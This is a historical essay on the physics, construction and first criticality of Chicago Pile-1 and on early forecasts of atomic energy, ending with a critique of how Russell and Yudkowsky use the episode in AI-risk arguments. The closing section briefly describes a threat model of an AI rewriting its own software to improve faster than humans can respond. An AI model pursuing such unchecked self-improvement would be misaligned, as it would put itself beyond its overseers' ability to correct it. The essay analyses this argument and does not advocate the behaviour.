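A rough calculation from these numbers supports Bothe's advice to the German project not to use the Siemens graphite, although his reason was wrong. In the best American lattice, which used uranium metal, the uranium absorbed 871 of every 1,000 slow neutrons, and nearly all of the other 129 were lost in the graphite. The Siemens graphite absorbed almost 1.9 times as much as AGOT, so in the same lattice it would have absorbed about 240 neutrons for every 871 absorbed by the uranium. That lowers f from 0.871 to about 0.78 and k∞ from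 1.07 to 0.96. Designers could have recovered some of the loss by changing the proportions, but Park and colleagues cite a 1980 calculation that such a pile would still have had to be impractically large.

### Why lumps work better than a mixture

Gathering the uranium into lumps within the graphite loses fewer neutrons than the more obvious method of grinding up both materials and mixing them evenly. Anderson traced this idea to the group's review of the manganese experiment of summer 1939, in which uranium had captured a troublesome number of neutrons at its resonances. When discussion of this capture stalled, Fermi left the room for 20 minutes and came back with a rough estimate, which they printed. Nobody was satisfied with it, and Anderson spent the rest of the year measuring the effect for a doctoral thesis.

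Lumps help for two reasons. First, as in water, many neutrons can slow down in the spaces between the lumps. Second, if a neutron at a resonance energy does reach a lump, the outermost layer almost always absorbs it, so the uranium deeper inside captures hardly any. Slow neutrons penetrate further, though the outer layers shield the centre from some of these too. Lumping therefore lowers f a little but raises p a great deal.

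The rough method that gave a maximum k∞ of a little over 0.8 for uranium mixed with water also works for graphite:

| Arrangement | Carbon atoms per uranium atom | p | f | k∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even mixture, in the proportions Fermi used for his lattice | 140 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Even mixture, in the best proportions | 400 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Fermi's lattice of oxide lumps | 140 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.04 |

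All three rows are for purified graphite. No uniform mixture of natural uranium and graphite can reach 1, so a physicist who considered only such mixtures would have been right to reject graphite.

### Measuring k∞ in a pile that cannot run

Multiplying four uncertain factors could not give k∞ to within a percent. Fermi instead used an exponential pile, a column of the proposed lattice far too small to become critical, with a neutron source near its base. The density of neutrons spreading up the column falls exponentially with height, by a factor of e (about 2.72) over each distance b, called the relaxation length.

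Leakage through the sides makes the density fall, and anyone can calculate that part from the column's width. If the lattice absorbs more neutrons than it produces, the density falls faster than leakage alone would cause. If it produces more than it absorbs, the density falls more slowly. For a square column of width a,

k∞ = 1 + M² (2π²/a² − 1/b²),

where M, the migration length, depends on how far a neutron travels between its release and its absorption. Fermi's team estimated it from the density of the graphite and from the activity of foils with and without a cadmium cover.

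Fermi's report gives the data for pile number 18, which was 257 centimetres wide (counting a small allowance for how neutrons behave at the edge). Indium foils at two heights about 126 centimetres apart gave corrected activities of 34,161 and 4,587. The density had therefore fallen by a factor of 7.45, and

b = 126 ÷ ln 7.45 ≈ 62.7 centimetres.

If k∞ had been exactly 1, leakage alone would have made b 57.8 centimetres. With M² at 712 square centimetres,

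k∞ = 1 + 712 × (0.000299 − 0.000254) ≈ 1.032.

The result thus depended on a difference of five centimetres in the relaxation length. An error of one centimetre would have changed k∞ by only about 0.006. Overestimating M² by 10 percent would have raised k∞ by only 0.003, because M² multiplies a very small difference. This calculation is much less sensitive to error than predicting k∞ from cross sections, where a 10 percent error in η alone changes the answer by 10 percent.

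### From 0.87 to 1.07

Fermi's group could not build the first large exponential pile until it had $40,000 and enough material, which arrived by the end of September 1941. The group heated uranium oxide powder to drive off moisture and soldered it into eight-inch cubical tins. Fermi recruited some of the Columbia football team for the packing and put on a lab coat to help, but Anderson said "he was out of his class". The pile stood eleven feet high on a base eight feet square.

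The result was 0.87. Anderson thought this fairly promising, since purer materials, better geometry and denser uranium could all raise it. Samuel Allison, a Chicago physicist who visited the group, remembered the figure as 0.88 in recollections printed by the IAEA, the UN's atomic energy agency. According to Allison, Fermi found the number not very encouraging and rightly suspected the oxide. This was still the position on 6 December 1941, when the US government announced an all-out effort on uranium. The work moved to Chicago early in 1942, where Arthur Compton directed what became the Metallurgical Laboratory.

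The figures for May and autumn 1942 below come from Park and colleagues and from Fermi's report, and the July figure from Smyth's account of the project:

| Date | k∞ | What had improved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 1941 | 0.87 | – |
| May 1942 | 0.995 | Purer graphite from Speer, along with changes in the uranium and the geometry |
| July 1942 | 1.007 | Purified uranium oxide |
| Autumn 1942 | 1.032 | Oxide pressed into dense, roughly spherical lumps, in Speer graphite |
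| Autumn 1942 | 1.039 | The same lumps in AGOT graphite |
| Autumn 1942 | 1.07 | Uranium metal in the best AGOT graphite |

The graphite improved because Norman Hilberry and Allison visited Speer's works in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. Speer had found that coke from the nearby Kendall Oil Company refinery contained unusually little boron. At the physicists' request, it also stopped lining its furnaces with a dirtier coke, a change that halved the yield. National Carbon, a much larger company, then made AGOT from the same kind of coke. It raised the furnace temperature from 2,400 to about 3,000 degrees Celsius and had the workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap.

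Park and colleagues call the Speer result of May the lucky break that the physicists needed. But purer graphite can't explain all of the jump from 0.87. Replacing ordinary AGX with Speer in the oxide lattice would raise k∞ by about 0.03, a quarter of the increase, so the rest must have come from the uranium, its density and the geometry. Even so, the pressed oxide lattice would have had a k∞ of about 1.00 with AGX, compared with 1.03 with Speer, and no pile of a practical size would have become critical.

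Chemists purified the uranium by dissolving it in ether, a method Fermi had tried in 1940. Uranium metal gave the best result because it is about three times as dense as pressed oxide, so a lump exposes less surface for the same amount of uranium. But by November 1942 Fermi had only about six tons of the metal.

### Building Chicago Pile-1

By July 1942 the results were good enough for Fermi's group to choose a design for a full-size pile, according to ChemTeam's *The First Atomic Pile*, a reposted narrative of the experiment. In the two months before 15 November, the groups under Anderson and Walter Zinn built and measured as many as 16 more exponential piles. The full-size pile was meant for a new building in the Argonne Forest outside Chicago, but labour trouble delayed the building. Fermi persuaded Compton that the experiment would be safe under the stands of the university's disused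 football stadium.

Construction started on 16 November. Zinn ran the day shift and Anderson the night shift. They had no detailed blueprints and settled the layout day by day in Fermi's office. The best graphite and the uranium metal went near the middle, where they mattered most, because the effect of an absorber depends on the square of the neutron density. The metal made up about 13 percent of the uranium by weight but had nearly two-fifths of the influence on k. In all, the workers machined 40,000 graphite bricks, drilled 22,000 holes and put in 19,480 lumps of uranium. The graphite, including a supporting pier, weighed 385 tons, and the uranium metal and oxide weighed about 46 tons.

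Fermi's team planned to build a sphere of about 75 layers inside a tent of balloon cloth. If k had turned out slightly too low, they could have removed the air, whose nitrogen absorbs neutrons.

From the fifteenth layer on, the crews measured the neutron activity regularly. As the pile approached the critical size, they kept strips of cadmium in it and carefully removed them once a day to take the measurement. They needed no radium source, because a few uranium nuclei are always splitting on their own and releasing neutrons. An indium foil left overnight near the centre gave the activity A, in counts per minute.

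The count follows the 1/(1 − k) formula, which makes it a poor guide to how many layers remain, so Fermi instead plotted R²/A, where R is the pile's radius and A is the activity at its centre. If k∞ were exactly 1, A would be proportional to R², and the ratio would stay constant as the pile grew. With k∞ above 1, A grows faster than R², and the ratio falls to zero when the pile becomes critical. The unfinished pile was a sphere with its top missing, so for R Fermi used the effective radius of a flattened ellipsoid of about the same shape.

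The first four columns below come from Fermi's report. The last shows where a straight line through each point and the one above it reaches zero.

| Layers built | Activity A | Effective radius (cm) | R²/A | Predicted critical layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 200 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 265 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 | 54.3 |
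| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

For the last row, R²/A fell by 15.5 over three layers, or about 5.2 per layer. At that rate, the remaining 9.5 would reach zero after another 1.8 layers, which puts the critical point at 55.8 layers. Fermi's own curve reached zero at about the 56th layer, and the crew built 57 for a small margin.

The straight-line predictions start too low and rise towards the right answer. At 36 layers, when the activity was still less than 4 percent of what it would be at 54, the prediction was already within seven layers of the right answer. The curve flattens towards the end, perhaps because the upper layers were smaller than originally planned and the poorer materials were near the outside. In a 1965 interview on Voices of the Manhattan Project, Anderson recalled, without being sure, that they had expected the pile to become critical at the 51st layer. Judging by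 the table, this could be a genuine memory of an earlier estimate.

The exponential piles had also provided a forecast before construction. Fermi averaged their results, weighting each lattice by its influence, and the average corresponds to a critical radius of about 367 centimetres. The pile became critical without having its air pumped out, at an effective radius of 355 centimetres, about 3 percent smaller than forecast. The exponential piles had underestimated k∞ by only 0.003 or 0.004. The 75 layers in the plan were a deliberate allowance for error, since *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* describes the finished pile as three-quarters of the height needed on the most cautious estimates.

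### 2 December 1942

Anderson's shift finished the 57th layer during the night of 1 December. (Park and colleagues write that Fermi added the last graphite on 2 December, but Anderson's account is first-hand.) Anderson removed all but one of the cadmium strips, and the neutron count showed that removing the last one would make the pile critical. He was greatly tempted to do so, but Fermi had foreseen this and made him promise to lock all the strips back in and go to bed.

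The next day George Weil pulled out the last cadmium rod a step at a time while Fermi watched the counters. As long as k was below 1, the count rose after each step and levelled off. Fermi used each new level to work out, on a pocket slide rule, how close the pile was to critical and to predict the result of the next step. His predictions grew more accurate as the rod came out. For the last step he asked for another twelve inches. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* recounts that he announced the count would climb this time and "not level off".

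The neutron intensity kept climbing. The counter's clicks merged into a roar, and the team switched to a chart recorder, whose scale they had to change repeatedly. Fermi announced that the pile had gone critical, then let it run as the 42 people present grew uneasy. Atomic Archive gives 3:36 p.m. as the accepted time, on Anderson's authority. The power reached about half a watt, and the neutron intensity dropped at once when the pile was shut down. Anderson remembered Fermi ordering "Zip in!" and Zinn letting go of a rope that held a safety rod out of the pile, but Fermi's report attributes the shutdown to the automatic safety device.

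With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006, and delayed neutrons, which Roberts's group had found in 1939, kept the growth slow. Prompt neutrons alone gave a multiplication factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.994, so growth depended on the delayed neutrons, which emerge some 13 seconds late on average. This delay stretches the average generation to about 0.085 seconds, and at a gain of 0.0006 per generation the intensity takes a little over two minutes to grow by a factor of e. Fermi's report gives this relaxation time as about two minutes and the doubling time as about one minute. These figures roughly agree, because doubling takes 0.7 times as long as growing by a factor of e. The claim in some accounts that the pile doubled every two minutes probably comes from confusing the doubling time with the relaxation time.

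The length of the run is less certain. Argonne National Laboratory gives 28 minutes, and *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* combines this with a doubling every two minutes to get a 16,000-fold increase. Fermi's calibration makes that increase very unlikely. Half a watt corresponds to about 2.2 million counts per minute at the centre. Dividing by 16,000 gives a starting level of about 140 counts per minute, which is lower than the pile had reached at 25 layers, before it was half built. A pile on the verge of becoming critical would have started from tens of thousands of counts per minute. With all the cadmium out, it would have taken less than ten minutes to increase perhaps a hundredfold from there. This fits Anderson's memory of Fermi waiting "another minute, then another". A 28-minute run is possible only if the rod was closer to its critical position and the growth was slower.

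The pile proved easy to control. With the rod one centimetre from the critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours, and an operator could hold the power steady by moving the rod a centimetre or two now and then. The team had built an automatic regulator but hardly used it. On 12 December they ran the pile at about 200 watts and went no higher, because more power would have sent too much radiation into the street.

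## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Only two of the forecasts in the table below came with a probability. Most people who spoke about atomic energy in these years instead called it remote, unlikely or inevitable. Most of the rows come from Badash and colleagues. The rows on the bomb project also draw on Ord and on what the historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace.

| Date | Who | Proposition | Confidence stated | Evidence at the time | Outcome |
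| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1914 | H. G. Wells, in a novel | Artificial radioactivity in 1933, a war with atomic bombs in 1956 | None (fiction) | Radium gives off energy at a rate nobody could change | Artificial radioactivity in early 1934, atomic bombs in 1945 |
| 1924 | Haldane | People will use atomic energy, but only after reaching the moon | None | Physicists could change nuclei one at a time | Reactor in 1942, moon landing in 1969 |
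| September 1933 | Rutherford | Bombarding atoms will not yield useful power | Flat, or limited to "present knowledge", depending on the report | About one proton in 10⁸ reacts | True of proton beams, false of all methods |
| 1934 | Landau | Nuclear energy is within reach if a reaction started by neutrons releases neutrons | Conditional | The neutron, but no such reaction | Correct |
| 1934 | Szilard | Some element will sustain a neutron chain, perhaps beryllium | Enough to file patents | A wrong published mass for helium | Right about the principle, wrong about beryllium |
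| January 1936 | Bohr | Practical nuclear energy is becoming more remote | Firm | Experiments on neutron capture | Chain reaction within seven years |
| January 1939 | H. C. Dickinson, US National Bureau of Standards | Atomic energy is possible but unattainable in practice | Firm | The inefficiency of accelerators | News of fission arrived the same month |
| About 1 February 1939 | Fermi | Fission releases neutrons, which could make a chain reaction possible | 10 percent | Fission, but no count of neutrons | Neutrons within weeks, chain reaction in 1942 |
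| April 1939 | Bohr | A bomb would take a whole country's effort | Firm | Slow neutrons split only the rare isotope | 0.4 percent of US GDP in the peak year |
| Late April 1939 | G. P. Thomson | Uranium can serve as a power source | About even | The French value of 3.5 neutrons per fission | Chain reaction in 1942 |
| By September 1939 | Tizard | Nobody can make a bomb | Firm | No estimate for pure uranium-235 | Bombs in 1945 |
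| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | About a pound of uranium-235 is critical | "Fairly confident" | A guessed cross section | About 46 kilograms |
| Late 1942 | Vannevar Bush | Bombs by about the start of 1945, for $400 million | Very high | The MAUD report and American research | July 1945, about $2 billion |
| Autumn 1942 | Fermi's group | A pile of about 367 centimetres' effective radius will be critical | A large margin for error in the plans | Exponential piles | Critical at 355 centimetres |

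Two probabilities are far too few to show whether these physicists were well calibrated, but we can still ask whether each forecast followed from what its author knew.

### Unreasonable, or only wrong

Rutherford's arithmetic was correct, so he can fairly be criticised only for the conclusions he drew from it. A 1939 biography, quoted by the editors of Szilard's *Reminiscences*, has him saying that nobody can control atomic energy to a commercially valuable extent, and "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". If he said this, he went beyond his evidence, because figures for proton beams don't show what neutrons might do. Ord writes that Rutherford repeated the moonshine claim until he died in 1937. That is a little unfair, since in January 1936 he named slow neutrons as a possible route to useful atomic energy. Later that year he said he doubted whether even the most imaginative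 scientist could, "except in rare cases", foresee where a discovery would lead.

Bohr's 1936 forecast seems harder to defend. He drew a conclusion about nuclear energy in general from what would happen if physicists hit nuclei harder. Szilard and Landau had already realised that a reaction that supplied its own neutrons would not need harder collisions. Bohr's 1939 forecast was much better. He identified the real obstacle, separating uranium-235, and was right that it would take an enormous factory, but he wrongly assumed that no country would build one.

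Fermi's ten percent looks too low if it referred only to whether fission releases neutrons. Physicists already knew that the fragments had too many neutrons, so it would have been surprising if none had escaped. Ten percent is easier to defend as an estimate of the chance that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, because nobody knew how many neutrons uranium would absorb without splitting. Fermi also began an experiment to find out.

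Szilard's mistake about beryllium was understandable, because he relied on a published mass of helium that was wrong. Frisch and Peierls correctly concluded that a bomb was possible, but they had no measurement to support their confidence in a critical mass of about a pound. Tizard's pessimism was reasonable for a bomb made of tons of ordinary uranium, the kind most people then imagined. But he was wrong to rule out every kind of bomb before anyone had worked out the critical mass of pure uranium-235, a calculation that nearly everyone else in the field had also failed to do.

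### Errors about physics, scale, cost and time

Several of the physics errors came from correct reasoning about the wrong arrangement of uranium and moderator. Ord reports that Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures of the two. In 1940 they concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which was true of even mixtures. They looked at other layouts only in 1943, after spies told them that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, and then found the lattice almost at once. German physicists mostly used layers and did not try a lattice until February 1945. In each case a simple check would have exposed the mistake, but nobody made one because the question seemed settled.

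Ord also includes Francis Perrin's May 1939 estimate of the critical mass among the forecasts. Perrin estimated 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back. Ord describes these as figures for uranium-235, but Perrin calculated them for ordinary uranium. Comparing them with the true figure of 46 kilograms for uranium-235 therefore makes the improvement from 1939 to 1941 look larger than it was.

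Errors about scale and cost lasted longer. The cost of a bomb depended on the critical mass multiplied by the work of separating each kilogram, and as late as 1940 both numbers were very uncertain. The table compares some forecasts with Ord's figures for what happened, and with Wellerstein's for Bush:

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAUD committee, July 1941: plant for ten bombs a year | $20 million | At least $870 million | More than 40 times too low |
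| MAUD committee: running cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million | About 70 times too low |
| Bush, late 1942: cost of the project | $400 million | About $2 billion | 5 times too low |
| Bush, late 1942: first bombs | About the start of 1945 | July 1945 | About six months too early |

The MAUD committee's estimate of the running cost was 70 times too low, partly because it assumed a bomb would contain 10 kilograms of uranium-235, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained about 51. Per kilogram, the estimate was still 13 or 14 times too low. The committee's estimate of the explosive yield was closer. Its summary figure of 1,800 tons of TNT from 25 pounds is equivalent to about 160 tons per kilogram, and Ord's reading of the report gives 360. The Hiroshima bomb produced about 250 tons per kilogram.

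By 1941 physicists could predict a bomb's energy per kilogram to within a factor of two, while misjudging the cost of the factory by a factor of 40. They had begun to measure the nuclear properties that determined the energy, but the cost depended on machinery that nobody had built.

Bush forecast the date far more accurately than the cost. Wellerstein called the accuracy "something of a coincidence", because the project did not go quite as Bush expected. But the accurate date and the inaccurate budget are probably connected, because a manager with a nearly unlimited budget can meet a date by overspending. Ord notes that the managers could put more money into whichever type of bomb was falling behind, and the uranium and plutonium bombs, which needed very different work, fell on Japan three days apart.

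Scientists who did not anticipate such a budget had expected a much longer wait. According to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists in 1939 thought that if anyone built a fission weapon, it would be the next generation, but the first one took six and a half years.

### How far the evidence of spring 1939 could move Fermi

The following calculation is an illustration, and Fermi did nothing like it as far as anyone knows. Take the proposition that uranium can sustain a chain reaction in some arrangement, and start from his ten percent, which is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes's rule says that

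new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the proposition is true than if it is false. To reach 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, the evidence must have a ratio of 9. For 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, it must have a ratio of 36.

Experiments in March and April found that each fission releases about two neutrons or more. If a chain reaction is possible, a careful experimenter should almost certainly find this. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on how often experimenters would get the same result if a chain reaction were impossible. To justify a probability of 50 percent, they would have to get it no more than one time in nine, and to justify 80 percent, no more than one time in 36.

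That depends on why Fermi was doubtful. Imagine 100 cases that all fit what he knew in February. In ten of them a chain reaction works. In some of the other 90 fission releases too few neutrons, and in the rest it releases enough but something else prevents the reaction, such as absorption by uranium-238. Measuring the neutrons can eliminate only the cases with too few. The last three columns give the probability of a chain reaction after a perfect measurement, after one measurement that wrongly finds enough neutrons one time in twenty, and after two such measurements with independent errors:

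| Cases with too few neutrons | Cases with another obstacle | Perfect measurement | One measurement | Two measurements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 30 | 25 percent | 23 percent | 25 percent |
| 80 | 10 | 50 percent | 42 percent | 50 percent |
| 87.5 | 2.5 | 80 percent | 59 percent | 79 percent |

The agreement between Paris and New York matters a good deal in the last row but hardly at all in the first, where most of the remaining doubt is about something neither group measured. To end at 80 percent, Fermi would have needed to believe in February that almost nothing except a shortage of neutrons could prevent a chain reaction. He had little reason to believe that, and the other obstacles turned out to be serious, since ordinary water fails as a moderator and most graphite was too impure.

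Thomson's even chance in late April therefore looks about right. Szilard was much surer. OSTI quotes his recollection that on the night he saw the neutrons he had "very little doubt" that the world was headed for grief. If that means 95 percent, someone starting from Fermi's ten percent would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 171. Szilard presumably started much higher, and from 50 percent a ratio of 19 would have been enough. Two people who saw the same pulses could reasonably have reached very different probabilities because they started from different ones.

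### From an unknown mechanism to a measured curve

Before 1939, forecasters did not know of any reaction that could sustain a chain. They could say what such a reaction would have to do, as Landau did, but could not predict its discovery even a few weeks ahead. Vernadsky's range, from the near future to a century, was about as precise as the evidence allowed. The nine years between Szilard's idea and the Chicago pile were less of a warning than they seem, because for the first five he could not have named a date. He gave up just before the discovery that proved him right.

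Fission replaced the missing mechanism with missing numbers. By late April 1939 a physicist could give a sensible probability that a reactor would work, more than three and a half years before one did, and could say roughly what materials it would need. A confident yes or no was still out of reach. Fermi recalled in 1954 that each of the main factors in k∞ was uncertain by about 20 percent. For three independent factors the combined error is

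√(0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.35,

so a calculated k∞ of 1.0 could mean anything from about 0.65 to 1.35. Fermi also thought that temperament affected the published values, with optimists tending to push them up and pessimists like himself keeping them low.

The exponential piles avoided this problem by measuring k∞ as a whole. In September 1941, fifteen months before the pile ran, Fermi's group knew that their lattice's k∞ was 13 percent below 1. By July 1942, five months before the pile ran, they had a lattice with k∞ above 1 and mainly needed to build a large enough pile. During construction they could extrapolate from a measured curve. The crew added about three and a half layers a day on average, so the first fairly good estimate, at the 36th layer, came roughly six days before construction ended.

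That curve related neutron activity to the size of the pile, so Fermi could use it to predict a date only because he knew how fast his crew was stacking graphite. No comparable curve showed how soon k∞ would rise from the 0.87 measured in September 1941. That depended on oil-refinery coke, ether purification and deliveries of uranium metal, which a physicist could not have extrapolated from a single measurement.

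A promising measurement also did not always lead to action. Ord dates the first German test reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed to April 1942, three months before the Americans reached that point. Heisenberg realised after the war that this had been the time to ask for a much larger programme, but the German physicists did not do so. After an accident and a loss of priority, their reactor never became critical.

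An unknown mechanism can also turn up late in a field people think they understand. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute.

### Who foresaw it

Ord counts two people, Szilard and Landau, who thought of a neutron chain reaction before fission was discovered. Three more (Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer) thought of it independently within about a week of the news of fission. Ord concludes that the chain reaction was very easy to discover once fission was known.

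Both counts are probably too low, since Dunning, judging by his notebook, belongs in the second group and perhaps in the first. But adding a few names would not change the conclusion. The rare insight was fission, and anyone who waited for others to recognise the danger would have had about a week's notice before many of them did.

Badash and colleagues judge forty years of scientific discussion "not, with hindsight, especially innovative or profound", and argue that scientists are no more prescient than other people outside their own work. They attribute this partly to a lack of imagination and partly to training, which teaches scientists to stay close to their data. Their most useful finding is that the optimists were extrapolating too. Nearly all of them hoped to make known processes more efficient, and none predicted that a nucleus would break into large pieces. In 1936 Rutherford proposed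 a government "Prevision Committee" to look out for discoveries that might harm the public. Such a committee would probably not have predicted fission, but it might have asked someone to calculate a critical mass in the spring of 1939.

Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard is more favourable to him. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the study, credits him in its announcement, *New report*, with several successful predictions, including the chain reaction itself, a bomb thousands of times stronger than any then in use, and a major part for such bombs in the war against Germany. The first two hold up well, but the third is doubtful, because Germany surrendered two months before the first bomb was ready and its own project never came close to building one. MIRI also says that Szilard's patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military, so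 predicting correctly achieved little for him in 1934.

### Forecasts that people forgot

Szilard is famous for an idea that worked, and Wellerstein wondered in the interview with Grace whether a visionary is just "a crank who later turns out to be correct". Badash and colleagues describe an idea of Szilard's that did not work. He took Rutherford a plan in which alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford's figure of one proton in 10⁸ rules out any chain of that kind. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller that he "was thrown out of Rutherford's office". People who retell the moonshine story rarely mention that Rutherford was right about this plan.

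Many confident predictions from these years failed. In 1900 the chemist Henry Bolton asked whether bicycles would soon carry radium lamps. Newspapers in 1903 reported that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world. In January 1933 Arno Brasch of Berlin was optimistic about using lightning on a Swiss mountain to accelerate particles. In May 1939 William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles across. Histories of the bomb still mention Wells's novel because he predicted artificial radioactivity to within about a year and the war to within eleven years.

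Ord argues from Rutherford's case, and others like it, that dismissals by prominent experts are weaker evidence than they seem. That may be true, but a list of famous mistakes can't show how often such dismissals are wrong, because it leaves out the ones that held up. Before fission, people had proposed getting atomic power by speeding up radioactive decay, firing protons at nuclei, tapping lightning, and using Szilard's alpha-particle scheme, his carbon–beryllium cycle, beryllium alone or indium. An expert who rejected each of these seven proposals would have been right every time, but would still have been wrong to conclude that no method would ever work. Rutherford did conclude that, if the 1939 biography quotes him correctly.

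## How the episode has been used in arguments about AI

Writers who warn about advanced AI often retell this history and draw three conclusions from it, which need quite different evidence. They argue that an expert's dismissal of a technology is weak evidence against it, that a process with a threshold can look slow until it crosses that threshold, and that people should take precautions before anyone has proved a danger real.

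### Rutherford and the 24 hours

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cites Rutherford against people who are sure that human-level AI will never arrive. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) write that Rutherford made his "moonshine" remark less than 24 hours before Szilard invented the chain reaction, and that the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956. They argue from this record that few people could be very confident that AI researchers have only a negligible chance of success. If the chance is not negligible, some research on making such machines safe is worth paying for, just as home insurance is.

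One famous failure is nearly enough for this argument, which only has to rule out near-certainty. The 24-hour interval is more doubtful, because the only evidence that Szilard had the idea in September 1933 is his own memory. *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024) quotes his recollection, which also includes the condition "if we could find an element", and he could not find one for five years.

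Russell later made a stronger claim in a BBC Reith Lecture that The Herald quotes, saying that releasing atomic energy went from impossible to "essentially solved in less than 24 hours". This is wrong, because the essential question in 1933 was whether any element multiplies neutrons, and nobody could answer it before 1939. Russell also described Rutherford as answering a question about the next thirty years, whereas *Nature* described a warning near the end of a survey talk. The added question turns the remark into a forecast with a deadline, which makes the failure look clearer than it was.

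How much an expert's dismissal should count depends on how often experts dismiss technologies that will never work and how often they dismiss those that will. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rates are 90 percent and 50 percent. A dismissal is then 1.8 times as likely for a technology that will never work, so it lowers an even chance of success to 36 percent. Stories like Rutherford's show only that the second rate is above zero. To estimate either rate, someone would have to count all the dismissals, including those of the radium schemes that hardly anyone remembers.

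In the nuclear case, a dismissal was about as reliable as the reasoning behind it. Rutherford had figures for proton beams, but Tizard had none for a bomb of pure uranium-235. A listener could have asked each of them what he had calculated and whether the calculation covered every method of releasing nuclear energy.

### Fermi and the missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) for people who would postpone safety work until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area, is clearly close. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent responded. Only 10 percent did when two actors beside them ignored the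 smoke, and in five of eight groups of three students, nobody did. Yudkowsky concludes that people wait until reacting is socially safe, and that a fire alarm makes it safe even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door.

The rest of Yudkowsky's argument relies on history. In 1901, two years before he and his brother flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. If even they could not foresee their own success, people outside the leading project were even less likely to. Researchers also tend to judge how far away an advance is by how hard the work feels with current tools, which Yudkowsky thinks was Rutherford's mistake. He concludes that no sign short of AGI itself will convince everyone that AGI is near, so anyone who waits for one will start too late.

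Fermi is a poor example of this. His ten percent estimate was for whether a chain reaction was possible, not when it would happen, and he gave it before anyone had measured how many neutrons fission releases. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said in 1940 that useful fission power was fifty years away, but admits he kept no citation. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, goes further and describes Fermi as a sceptic "almost until the moment" the pile ran. But Fermi's group had a lattice with k∞ above 1 by July 1942, five months earlier, and Yudkowsky concedes in the 2017 essay that Fermi saw how to produce a chain reaction three months before he built the pile.

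The closest thing to a fire alarm, in Yudkowsky's sense, was the French estimate of neutrons per fission in April 1939. Physicists in Britain and Germany went to their governments soon afterwards, but Tizard and Lindemann still ruled out a bomb that September. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, since the best public evidence of the decade persuaded only some experts.

One reader responded to the essay with the example of a twenty-sided die. Someone rolling it until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. So a long estimate shortly before a breakthrough need not mean that anyone reasoned badly. The estimate is still of some use, because the chance of a 1 in the next two rolls is just under 10 percent, so a person who bets against it will usually win.

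### The pile as a model of AI that improves itself

Yudkowsky's other use of the episode concerns the Chicago pile. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at everything intellectual would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what return such a machine would get from reinvesting its abilities in improving itself, and uses k as a picture of that return:

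| Return | Argument for it | What would happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k below 1 | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power | AI replaces little skilled human thinking, and life goes on much as before |
| k slightly above 1 | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries, and AI would join in gradually | Growth speeds up smoothly, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to year |
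| Prompt k far above 1 | People could never redesign their own brains, but an AI could rewrite its own software | One AI improves very quickly, before anyone can build new chip factories |

In the first case, Yudkowsky supposes that an amount of work w improves the AI by only log(w). If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the first gain is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the gain to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. The word "prompt" in the last case comes from prompt neutrons, which correspond to rewriting software, while delayed neutrons correspond to building chip factories.

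Yudkowsky argues from four premises. A process that feeds on its own output grows only if the return is above a threshold. A small change can carry it past that threshold. Someone who watches only the output will then extrapolate wrongly. Fermi could calculate the threshold from theory, but nobody has such a theory for intelligence. Yudkowsky concludes that we may be able to work out whether AI can grow this way, but shouldn't expect to predict when it would cross the threshold.

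Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy. But in a separate blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he calls the same story an "important lesson of history", so readers could reasonably take it as an analogy.

The picture also leaves out speed, because k measures growth per generation. Savings that earn 2 percent a year have a k of 1.02 and take 35 years to double. Fermi's pile had a k even closer to 1, but its reaction rate doubled in a minute or two because its generations were much shorter.

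### What the builders saw and what the public saw

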